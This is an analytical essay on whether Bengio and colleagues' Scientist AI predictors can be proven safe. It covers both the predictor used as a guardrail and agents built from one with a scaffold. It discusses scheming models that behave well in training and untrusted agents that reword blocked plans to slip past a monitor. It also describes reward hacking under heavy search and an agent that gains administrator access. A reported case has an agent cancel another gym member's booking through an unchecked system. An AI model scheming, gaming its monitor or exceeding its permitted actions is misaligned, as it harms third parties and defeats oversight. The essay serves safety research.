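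A tiny R_shell also makes a small C_bad harder to guarantee. Suppose that R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but that for some unforeseen reason one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor. C_bad would then be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴. The calculation for the chatbot is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that training can't multiply the dangerous fraction by a factor that large.

### Do random networks tell us about trained ones?

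Researchers have already debated an argument of this kind for the opposite conclusion. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a "counting argument" for expecting schemers, which are AIs that behave well during training so that they can pursue their own goals later. According to this argument, a great many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, and only a few of them are goals its developers want, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

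Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that similar reasoning would imply that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since there are far more ways to do that than to learn the underlying pattern. But trained networks often do well on new examples. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* concludes that the counting arguments provide roughly zero evidence that an AI will become deceptive even if nobody trains it to achieve goals.

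This criticism removes one reason to expect a scheming predictor, but it also weakens the argument that the predictor would be safe, because R_shell also comes from counting. We can infer little from the number of dangerous networks unless we know which networks training tends to produce.

The argument in Bengio and colleagues' paper is more careful than a simple count. It compares networks with the same loss, so it doesn't rely on random networks being incompetent, and it includes training's biases explicitly, as C_bad. The main reason it gives for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards danger. But training can favour a property that nobody rewarded. For example, common training methods tend to find networks that generalise, even though the training score measures only fit to the training data.

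### Could training produce a goal by accident?

Training might also favour goal-directed reasoning without anyone rewarding it. Researchers call the result an inner optimiser, a process inside a trained network that searches for ways to achieve some aim of its own. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because consequentialist reasoning is more general than a collection of rules of thumb.

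A reader of that post objected that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones, rather than by telling an agent to predict. This is right about how training works, but it doesn't establish what kind of network will fit the observations best.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies whatever happens inside the network. An inner optimiser would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and they argue that such patterns are rare in every band. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out, and that the Explainer puts reasons into words, which gives people a chance to notice a hidden aim.

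The reply that dangerous errors would be rare is weaker than it looks. An inner optimiser's errors would all serve the same aim, so they would occur together, much like the errors of a predictor with a blind spot. If training favoured inner optimisers because they predict well in general, dangerous errors could become common even if no one rewarded those errors.

Training might also penalise the errors very little. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of training, and the network gives false answers only to the one in 10,000 of them that resemble a real opportunity to gain power. Training would then penalise it on only one question in a million. A lack of memory wouldn't necessarily prevent the errors either, because the network's weights could produce the same kind of false answer whenever such an opportunity appeared.

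The type of training signal gives a better reason for optimism. If someone trained a capable system for years on a company's share price, the result would almost certainly be a powerful agent, because training would keep whatever behaviour raised the price. Reinforcement learning on shorter tasks pushes less strongly in this direction, and the predictor's training, which scores single answers against fixed data, pushes much less still. The predictor should therefore be less likely than an agent to develop accidental goals from the same amount of training. But it may need much more training than an agent to reach the same ability, which could cancel some of the advantage, and nobody has measured the net effect.

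*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the different worry that training on human text produces a model that can play a malicious character. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already described the related danger that a model might predict what other, possibly dangerous, AI systems would write.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being one. If the evidence suggested that such an agent was at work, an honest predictor would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would block more. This is convincing for a predictor close to the posterior, because it estimates how likely the malicious agent is and doesn't answer as that agent would. The reply helps less if the network's estimates differ from the posterior in exactly these cases.

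### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can affect what it predicts even if it has no goals. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces a low risk, customers keep their money in the bank and the true risk is 10%. If it announces a high risk, they withdraw their money and the true risk is 99%. Both 10% and 99% would therefore be accurate forecasts.

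If developers scored the predictor on what happened next, it would score better by causing the panic. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared error, so lower is better. For an accurate forecast p, the expected score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. The alarming forecast has the lower error because it makes the outcome more certain.

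Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" can't improve its score by influencing its readers, because it is scored only on the occasional answers that are erased before anyone reads them. But its forecasts therefore describe a world in which nobody has read them, so they can be wrong when people do.

Fornasiere and colleagues borrow from this line of work but ask about the published forecast directly. During training, the predictor has to estimate what the risk would be if the system announced 10%, 99% or some other value. After deployment, the scaffold searches for values that would still be correct once announced and selects one by a written rule. Bengio and colleagues would have it select the one with the lower risk of harm, which for the bank is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as selecting the forecast that leaves the outcome least certain,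 which here would also be 10%. If no value would stay correct, the scaffold can use the one that comes closest.

This is a good solution to the problem of incentives. The predictor gets no reward for causing a panic, and people can inspect the rule used to make the choice. But the predictor also has to predict how people would react to each announcement, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. The training data will contain few examples of people reacting to this system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the data. It is unclear whether what the predictor learns from these cases would apply to a bank run.

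### What the argument leaves out

Critics do not appear to have published a detailed response to Theorem 5.26 since July 2026. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concerns the team's earlier work, but its main objection applies here too: formal safety guarantees tend to place the dangerous case outside some boundary, and checking the boundary can be as hard as solving the original problem. For the 2024 results on cautious risk estimates, the boundary is the assumption that the true theory is among those considered. For Theorem 5.26, it is the assumption that training doesn't greatly favour dangerous predictors, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. The theorem is still useful because it replaces a vague worry about hidden goals with two specific quantities that researchers can try to estimate.

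The paper includes a fallback for readers who doubt the assumption about training. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and using it behind the guardrail should become as safe as using the posterior itself. This result doesn't depend on C_bad, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited training. It also assumes that the predictor does approach the posterior and that the posterior is safe enough behind the guardrail.

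Even a very small chance of a dangerous predictor would leave many risks in place. Bengio and colleagues exclude the following from their safety argument:

- **Honest mistakes.** These are uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power. The argument also takes the posterior as its standard, so it doesn't show that the data contain enough evidence to recognise every hazard.
- **Misuse.** People could deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm.
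- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone could write questions or documents to mislead the predictor, or rig its training data or prior assumptions.
- **Several interacting predictors.** Predictors that are safe separately might not be safe together.
- **Agents built on top.** The argument doesn't cover a scaffold that uses the predictor to pursue goals.

Adversarial inputs are probably the most important exclusion for a monitor, because a predictor with no goals can still be fooled, and a monitor has to read text written by agents that may be trying to get past it.

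LawZero accurately describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. But in its plain-language account, LawZero says flatly that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer". The paper supports the weaker claim that training gives the predictor no direct incentive to become one.

### Why a test could refute the claim but not confirm it

Bengio and colleagues claim that training very rarely produces a dangerous predictor, and they propose testing this by searching for dangerous predictors across many training runs. Such a test could clearly refute the claim. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors and found that 30 were dangerous, the true rate would probably be around 3%, and the claim would be false.

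Finding no dangerous predictors would be much weaker evidence. If researchers checked 1,000 predictors and found none that were dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 0.3%. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would have to train and check about three million predictors, which would be impossible at the scale of the leading models. They might also miss a dangerous predictor, because one that gives false answers only in rare situations could pass every test they thought of.

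R_shell is even harder to measure because it concerns random networks with the same loss as trained ones, and nobody could find such a network by drawing random weights until one predicted well. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are, or adding noise to training to explore networks with similar loss. They accept that these methods could refute the claim that R_shell is small but couldn't establish it without further argument.

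A more practical test would be to look for signs of a large C_bad. Researchers would take networks with similar loss and identify those that show some measurable stand-in for danger, such as a tendency to underestimate one type of harm. They would then check whether they can predict which networks have that tendency from information available to the training algorithm, such as the gradients it uses to adjust the weights and the curvature of the loss around each network. A strong link would suggest that training could favour dangerous networks by accident. No link would be encouraging, but only for that type of harm and for networks like the ones tested.

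## How could an agent be built out of a predictor?

A guardrail may not be enough to make an agent safe if the agent hides its goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called a Scientist AI guardrail a valuable line of defence but were unsure whether it could guarantee safety around such an agent. They suspected that stronger guarantees would also need limits on the agent's design, and suggested starting with a Scientist AI and turning it into an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest between an agent and a guardrail is "hopeless", because every neural network makes mistakes that a clever enough opponent can find. A developer who builds both may be able to avoid this contest.

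Bengio pointed out in the same interview that even a guardrail makes a choice when it decides whether to let an action through, though its only goal is to avoid danger. An agent chooses among more options, and it must also estimate how likely each one is to do what the user wants.

### From estimates to actions

The simplest design is a loop in which the predictor supplies the estimates and the scaffold makes the choices:

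1. The scaffold writes down the user's goal, the harms to avoid and what has happened so far.
2. It collects some possible actions.
3. For each action, it asks the predictor for the chance that the action will achieve the goal and the chance that it will cause harm.
4. It drops every action whose chance of harm is above the limit.
5. It chooses one of the remaining actions and runs it.
6. It adds the result to the description and returns to step 2.

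Suppose the online shop has a security hole, and its owner asks an agent to close it by the evening. The harm to avoid is losing customer data, and the limit is 1%. With invented numbers, the scaffold might compare three actions:

| Action | Chance of closing the hole | Chance of losing data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Install a patch on every server at once | 90% | 4% | Drop |
| B. Install it on one server, test it, then install it on the rest | 80% | 0.4% | Choose |
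| C. Change a firewall setting | 30% | 0.05% | Keep in reserve |

A is the most likely to close the hole, but its risk is above the limit. B and C are within the limit, and B is more likely to work, so the scaffold chooses B. After patching the first server, the scaffold repeats its queries. If the server runs normally, the estimated risk of patching the others will probably fall, and the agent continues. If the server corrupts some test records, the estimate should rise above 1%, and the scaffold can switch to C. If no action is within the limit, the scaffold takes the fallback action.

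The harm limit has to be a separate step. Bengio suggested asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, but a scaffold that picked the action with the highest combined probability would choose A. A has at least an 86% chance of closing the hole without losing data, even if its entire 4% chance of harm falls in cases where it closes the hole, while B has at most an 80% chance.

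A scaffold could instead subtract a penalty for risk. If losing data counts ten times as heavily as closing the hole, A scores 0.90 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.50, B scores 0.76, and C scores 0.295, so the scaffold would choose B. But an action with a 95% chance of success and a 1.5% chance of harm would score 0.80 and beat B, despite exceeding the 1% limit. A penalty lets a higher chance of success offset more risk, which a fixed limit prevents.

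The loop also gives the system a memory, which the predictor itself lacks between questions. Step 6 feeds the predictor's outputs and new observations into the next question. Bengio and colleagues note that doing this would turn the predictor into an agent, and they avoid it when they want a non-agentic system. However, the memory is a written record in the scaffold that people can read and edit, not a hidden state inside the network.

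The questions must also be worded to cover what would happen if the scaffold took an action, which can differ from what happened when other people took it. If engineers patch every server at once only when the patch is trivial, their records will contain few cases where doing so caused harm, but doing the same with a complicated patch could be much riskier. The 2026 theory paper avoids this problem in its questions about harm by treating the release of an answer as an intervention, and a scaffold could treat actions in the same way.

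For long tasks, the predictor also has to predict what the scaffold will do later. B closes the hole only if the scaffold responds sensibly to the test on the first server, and that response will depend on the predictor's later answers. So the predictor is partly predicting the behavior of a system that contains it.

### Where do the possible actions come from?

Ordinary code can rank three actions, but it can't invent a software patch. *AI Safety* assigns planning to the scaffold without specifying what generates the plans, and the choice of generator strongly affects how safe the agent is.

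An existing language model could propose the actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a loop that works this way. A model called the Actor proposes an action, a separate component assesses it against a set of policies, and a rule permits or refuses it. If the rule refuses it, the Actor receives feedback and proposes another action, until one passes or the allowed attempts run out.

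This arrangement is practical, but it is still a guardrail around an untrusted agent. If the language model has a hidden goal, it could propose only actions that serve that goal, and the predictor can't choose a better action that the model didn't propose. The feedback could also help the model find loopholes in the guardrail, a risk Bengio described to 80,000 Hours for agents trained on a guardrail's past refusals.

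The predictor could generate the actions itself. In Bengio's plan to use one network as both agent and guardrail, the agent part estimates how probable actions are. One possible version would predict which action someone probably took, given that they closed the hole and lost no data.

Suppose engineers facing this problem choose A 5% of the time, B 25% and C 70%. If we learn nothing else about the situation from their choices, then among the cases that ended well, they chose A in about 10%, B in 44% and C in 46%. An agent that drew its actions from these probabilities would favour actions that are both common and successful. It would still choose A one time in ten, so the scaffold would also need to apply the harm limit. The agent would rarely take an action that no engineer would think of, which makes it more predictable but limits what it can do.

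### Training a policy on the predictor's answers

Asking the predictor about every action is slow. A scaffold that compares 20 actions at each of 100 steps, with two questions per action, has to ask 4,000 questions. A developer could avoid most of this work by training a policy, which is a network that outputs an action directly. Training would run the policy on many tasks and reinforce the actions that the predictor rated likely to succeed and unlikely to cause harm.

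The finished policy would be faster than the loop, but it would be a new agent trained by a form of reinforcement learning. Training would reward it for actions that the predictor rates highly, including actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. Choosing actions in the loop doesn't change any network's weights, so no network learns to exploit these errors. The loop can still select such an action by chance when it compares many.

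The existing safety argument also doesn't cover a trained policy, because its theorem is about the predictor. Training the policy separately leaves the predictor's training unchanged. If one network is both predictor and policy, rewarding its actions for their predicted success would break the rule of consequence-invariant training, and it could also change the weights that produce the estimates of harm.

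The version in which the predictor estimates which action someone probably took might avoid this conflict. The estimate is a probability that follows from the data and the prior assumptions, so developers could train the predictor to make it like any other prediction, without a reward for success.

### Choosing the best action or sampling a good one

After the scaffold drops the dangerous actions, it can choose the remaining action most likely to succeed or draw one at random. If it draws B and C in proportion to their chances of success, it picks B about 73% of the time and C about 27%. The average chance of closing the hole is then about 66%, down from 80% when it always picks B.

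A developer might accept that loss because the action with the highest score is also the one whose score is most likely to be inflated by an error, especially when the scaffold compares many actions. Sampling weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. There is also no sharp line between sampling and picking the highest score. If the scaffold squares the chances of success before drawing, it picks B about 88% of the time, and if it raises them to the fifth power, about 99%. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that sampling plans with high probability might mimic reward maximisation and bring back similar weaknesses.

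### Choosing experiments

Their 2025 plan for scientific research already contains most of the loop, but people carry out the actions. The Scientist AI proposes theories that explain the existing data, then suggests experiments to help decide between them. People run the experiments, and the results become new data.

The goal in this case is information gain, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose the shop's website keeps crashing, and a software bug and a failing disk are equally likely causes. The disk's error log has a 95% chance of showing errors if the disk is failing and 5% if it is not. Reading the log has an expected gain of about 0.71 bits, where one bit would settle the question completely. Restarting the server stops the crashes 90% of the time if the cause is the bug and 20% if it is the disk, so its expected gain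 is about 0.40 bits. Pulling the disk while the server is running might settle the question, but it could destroy data, so a guardrail should reject it.

There are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that samples experiments, favouring those with a higher information gain. They would train it on simulated results, which the Scientist AI would produce by picking a plausible theory and predicting what the experiment would show if that theory were true. The training would therefore need no reward from the real world.

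Even an agent whose only goal is to gain information might tamper with the instruments to make results appear more informative. Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments the agent may consider, and treating the agent's own computations as separate from the world it studies. The first measure requires someone to recognise every form of tampering, and designers face the same difficulty when they define harm.

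### What Bengio claims about a safe agent

In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused for an agent. He said either system would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a random network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. The network starts out incapable, he explained, and training then penalises the large departures from the posterior that serious harm would require.

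As of early October 2026, LawZero appears to have published no proof of this for agents, so outside researchers can't yet check the claim. The theory paper that followed the interview covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave a safety case for agents built on top of it to future work. They require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, but they consider this sufficient only for the limited scaffold in that paper. *AI Safety*, which Bengio wrote with Qinghua Lu in September, spends a few paragraphs describing an agent made from a scaffold and a predictor but gives no proof.

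The argument also may not carry over easily to agents, because it relies on coordinated mistakes being rare, and an agent can cause harm even when all its predictions are accurate. If the designers forget to list a harm, the scaffold can choose an action that causes it, because the predictor correctly expects the action to achieve the user's goal. The agent can cause a listed harm only if the predictor underestimates the risk or the limit allows it, but a scaffold that compares many actions is more likely to find one whose risk the predictor has underestimated. A proof for agents would have to cover the scaffold's search as well as the predictor's training.

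Bengio would address the problem of search by training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't favour actions where the guardrail is uncertain. The predictor would give a confidence interval with each probability, and the system would reject a question if the answer was too unreliable.

Suppose a fourth action, D, has a 95% chance of closing the hole and an estimated 0.3% chance of losing data. On these estimates alone, D beats B. But if the interval for D's risk runs up to 6% and the interval for B's only up to 0.8%, a scaffold that applies the 1% limit to the upper end of each interval will reject D and choose B.

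This is a sensible precaution, and it removes any reward for defeating the guardrail. But it works only when the predictor's estimates reflect its uncertainty. If the predictor wrongly gave D a narrow interval of 0.2% to 0.4%, the scaffold would choose D. Bengio says the uncertainty estimates improve the chances of avoiding errors but the formal guarantees don't depend on them, which makes the missing proof more important.

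A commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview also asked how such an agent could be as competent as other agents using only prediction, without direct reinforcement learning. Bengio's answer is to train the predictor on records of what agents did and what happened next. The records could come from any agent, including ones trained by other methods. He compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world responds to actions and uses that knowledge to plan.

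For example, the predictor could learn from such records that clicking a certain button submits an order. The records are less useful in situations that no recorded agent has reached. The predictor would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn permanently from the experience of the agent built from it.

### Is the difference only a label?

A chess program can use a neural network to rate every legal move by its chance of leading to a win. The program seems to be a predictor if we call its output a rating, but it becomes a chess-playing agent if it plays the move with the highest rating. Because the network is the same in both cases, critics object that the distinction between predictors and agents is only a matter of what people call the output.

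The objection is correct about the complete system. If a perfectly honest rater is combined with a rule that plays the highest-rated move, the system will play to win as effectively as any other chess program of equal strength, and it is just as agentic even if its network is called a predictor.

But an honest rater differs from a network that chooses its ratings in order to win, because the honest rater's output depends only on what is true about the moves, not on what people will do with the ratings. Suppose the operator decides to play the move with the lowest rating. The honest rater gives the same ratings as before, and the operator loses. The other network, if it knew about the change, would give its best move the lowest rating.

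In an agent built from an honest predictor, the goal, the harms, the limit and the rule for choosing are all in the scaffold, where an engineer can read, change or delete them. In an ordinary agent, the prompt states a goal, but the network may also have goals from training that nobody can read. Bengio and colleagues therefore want any agency the system needs to be in code that people can audit.

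Readable goals can still lead to dangerous plans. Administrator access to every server would make almost any task in the shop easier, and an honest predictor's answers would reflect that. A scaffold given only the goal of closing the security hole could then choose a plan that takes this access, even though the network has no desire for power. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that asking for plans could bring back the risks of such intermediate goals, even without a reward function.

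*AI Safety* illustrates the problem with a small case reported by ABC News. An Australian man asked an agent to move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The man moved up to third and immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't.

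The agent in this case was an ordinary one, but the loop could have made the same choice. An honest predictor would have said that the cancellation was very likely to move the man up. A scaffold that checked only for harm to its user would have allowed it, while one that also checked for harm to other people could have rejected it. An engineer could find this fault by reading the list of harms, but only if they thought of other gym members before the agent acted. Inspectable code makes a bad instruction easier to find and correct, but the engineer can't tell from it in advance which plan will best satisfy the instruction.

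### Guaranteed safe AI

A different way to build safe agents is to prove that they meet a safety rule. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says on its page *Yoshua Bengio* that the proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks by mathematical proof that the AI meets the specification.

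Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan was to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA has also supported Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues list the agency among the funders of their 2026 paper.

The two designs have similar parts. In an agent built from a predictor, the predictor acts as the world model, and the list of harms and the limit act as the specification. The main difference is that a guardrail replaces the verifier, so the system relies on an estimate that an action is safe rather than a proof.

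Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the dominant approach to safety by design needs a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He considers writing such a formula essentially impossible in areas that involve people and society. Scientist AI uses ordinary language instead of a formula. In exchange, Bengio gives up on a 100% guarantee and promises only a vanishingly small chance of failure.

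An engineer at the shop could write a formal rule that no server may send records from the customer database to an address outside an approved list. A verifier might prove that a patch obeys this rule, and the proof would hold however cleverly an agent had written the patch, as long as the model of the servers was accurate. But the rule doesn't cover an agent that persuades an employee to read the records aloud over the phone. The ordinary-language rule "do not leak customer data" covers both cases, but the predictor can only estimate whether an action would break it.

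Developers can therefore use proofs for the parts of a system they can describe precisely and the predictor for the rest. *AI Safety* combines the predictor with independent verifiers, ordinary software controls and human approval. In the shop, the software could block the agent from the customer database, a verifier could check the patch against the formal rule, and the predictor could judge the agent's messages to staff.

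## What would an agent built this way have to show?

A predictor can be a very good monitor and still make a dangerous agent. Suppose it wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000. As a monitor, it checks only the plans that another system proposes. In an agent, the scaffold searches through many plans for one that scores well. If 10,000 of them are unsafe, the predictor passes ten on average, and if its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

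The scaffold still has to choose one of those ten over the safe plans. It will often do so if dangerous shortcuts work better than careful plans, as patching every server at once did in the shop example.

Few tasks would involve 10,000 unsafe plans. A scaffold that compares 20 actions at each of 100 steps considers 2,000. If one in twenty is unsafe, the predictor has about a 9.5% chance of passing at least one of those 100, which is almost a hundred times the figure for a single plan. The chance is lower if the mistakes are linked. In the extreme case, the predictor either catches every unsafe plan or passes them all, and the chance stays at 0.1%.

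An untrusted agent that keeps rewording a blocked plan also searches for its monitor's mistakes, so using a predictor as a monitor and building an agent from one differ only in degree. But an agent built from a predictor searches on every task by design, and it can find one of the predictor's mistakes even if no part of the system has a bad goal.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 100 projects it averages about 2.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation results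 but kept the finding that the overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces the basic observation to Harrison and March in 1984.

Goodhart's law describes a worse problem than the optimiser's curse, because searching harder can make the real result worse. With the optimiser's curse, the chosen option falls short of its estimate but may still be the best one available. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and the economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy.

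*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a reasonable guide to the common outputs, but output 3, the least acceptable, has the highest score. If the system draws one output at random, its average acceptability is 0.74. If it draws four and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84. With 20 draws, the average falls to 0.73, slightly worse than random choice, and with 100 draws it falls to 0.47, because 100 draws usually include output 3.

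### Measurements on reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's ratings as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate them. They generated many answers to each prompt, kept the one that a small model rated highest, and checked how the large model rated it.

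The true score followed a simple curve:

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's ordinary ones, α measures how much search helps at first, and β measures how strongly it backfires. The distance d grows slowly, from about 1.9 with 100 answers to 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

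The gain peaks when the distance d is α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would disappear only at about five million, so the decline can be gradual.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. This fits the 2025 claim by Bengio and colleagues that a Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, as long as developers use that power to train the predictor. Using it for a wider search makes the AI less safe.

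Later studies found a similar pattern. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues often saw it across a wide range of simulated environments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew.

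This is probably the closest evidence we have about a scaffold searching over a predictor's estimates. But reward models predict preferences rather than harm, and these curves describe average quality. Rare, severe errors could appear long before the average starts to fall. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger systems.

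An exact posterior would avoid the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the projects' true values average zero and vary as much as the estimation errors do, an estimate of 2 should be adjusted to 1. A posterior already includes this adjustment, so the option with the highest posterior estimate will be as good as estimated on average, provided the prior assumptions are right. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, and a search over thousands of plans could find the questions where the approximation is poor.

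### Limiting the damage from search

The simplest remedy is to search less. With ten unsafe plans instead of 10,000, the chance that the predictor passes one falls to about 1%. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the developer sees only the predictor's score, which can keep rising after the true value has begun to fall. Searching less also helps little if the network that proposes the plans has already learned which ones the predictor rates highly.

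A wider safety margin works well against random errors in the predictor's risk estimates. Suppose these errors are normally distributed, and an unsafe plan passes only if the predictor underestimates its risk by at least 3.1 standard deviations, which happens about once in 1,000 times. If the developer tightens the harm limit so that passing requires an underestimate of at least 4.75 standard deviations, this happens about once in a million times, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 unsafe plans passes falls to about 1%. A margin helps much less if the predictor consistently misses a certain kind of risk. For example, if it can't detect a certain kind of back door, it will rate a patch containing one as no riskier than a harmless patch.

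Another option is to lower a plan's score when there is reason to doubt it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, this kind of correction kept accuracy rising as the number of answers grew. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method designed for the worst case. As with guardrails, models trained on the same data can miss the same problems, and too much caution can rule out every useful plan.

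### Quantilisation

Choosing at random among good actions, instead of always taking the best, also weakens the effect of errors. Quantilisation is a version of this with a provable limit on the harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%.

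A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of actions makes each one at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution, so expected harm can grow at most tenfold. For the top 1%, the factor is 100 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If ordinary engineers cause an unnoticed leak once in 10,000 actions, the top-10% quantiliser would cause one at most once in 1,000. This limit applies even to harms that nobody listed or that the predictor misjudged, whereas a system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit.

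In the shop example, 5% of engineers patched every server at once, 25% patched one server first, and 70% changed the firewall. If these actions are ranked by chance of success, the top 10% contains all of the first group and a fifth of the second. A quantiliser picking at random from that 10% would patch every server at once half the time, ten times as often as the engineers did. It would still need the harm limit to exclude that action.

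The guarantee weakens quickly over long tasks. If the agent quantilises each of ten steps separately, a harm that requires ten particular actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Quantilising whole plans would keep the factor at ten, but the developer would need a distribution of complete, human-like plans.

More encouragingly, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that a related agent, which picks at random among high-reward states, has an average loss close to zero when only a small fraction of states give false rewards. Even so, the forum wiki page *Quantilization* calls the method more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A predictor trained on records of human actions might make it more practical by supplying the distribution of ordinary actions.

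Researchers could compare these remedies in simulated tasks where they know how harmful every plan is. With each remedy, they would have the scaffold search among 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 plans and record how often it chose a harmful one. LawZero appears to have published no such measurement.

### Goals in the whole system

LawZero also appears to have published no working agent built from its predictor, so there are no direct test results for the remaining requirements. The relevant evidence comes from theory and ordinary agents.

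The whole system has to be free of unintended goals, not just the predictor. Even if the predictor has none, the scaffold's written record could carry one from step to step. For example, an early step might add "keep the spare administrator account in case we need it" to the record, and later steps could then pursue that aim even though it appears nowhere in the code.

The 2026 theory paper suggests looking for outcomes that an agent would almost never reach without aiming for them, since intentions are hard to observe but reliably produce such outcomes. Researchers could give the agent hundreds of unrelated goals and look for outcomes that recur regardless of the goal. Suppose the agent ends up with extra credentials in 30% of runs, although only 2% of the tasks need them. The cause could be a hidden goal, or just that credentials are useful for many tasks, and both would be dangerous. Repeating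 the runs with the memory erased would help show whether the agent's notes were responsible. A clean result would cover only the outcomes the researchers thought to check.

### Retraining on the agent's own actions

No single training run rewards the predictor for its effects, but training it over a series of runs on the agent's own actions could have much the same result.

The agent that imitates engineers who closed the security hole and lost no data patches every server at once 10% of the time, patches one first 44% of the time, and changes the firewall 46% of the time. If the developer retrains the predictor on the agent's own actions, so that the agent imitates its own successes, the shares become about 14%, 61% and 24%, because the actions have been selected for success a second time. After ten rounds of retraining, they are about 31%, 69% and almost zero.

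Each round multiplies an action's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares, much as a simple form of reinforcement learning would. After enough rounds, the agent would almost always patch every server at once, because that action succeeds most often. It is also the action most likely to lose data. The harm limit would exclude it here, but would not exclude an action whose danger the predictor underestimates.

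One precaution is to label each record with who acted, so that the scaffold can request predictions of what human engineers would do. Researchers could test for feedback by retraining a predictor many times in a simulation and tracking an outcome that the agent can influence but nobody has asked for, such as receiving more administrator accounts. If that outcome became more common over successive versions, but not in a control series trained on human actions, the agent's data would be the likely cause.

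Fresh data from the agent can correct errors that search has exposed, and leaving it out altogether would lose this benefit. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, improves the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. They derive this from simplifying assumptions and do not test it.

### Unfamiliar situations and many copies

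An agent also creates situations that are missing from its training data. After months of the agent's patches, the shop's servers might be set up in a way that no engineer has tried. Gao and colleagues think this kind of departure from the training data was the main reason the true score fell in their experiments. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers become much longer than any in its training data.

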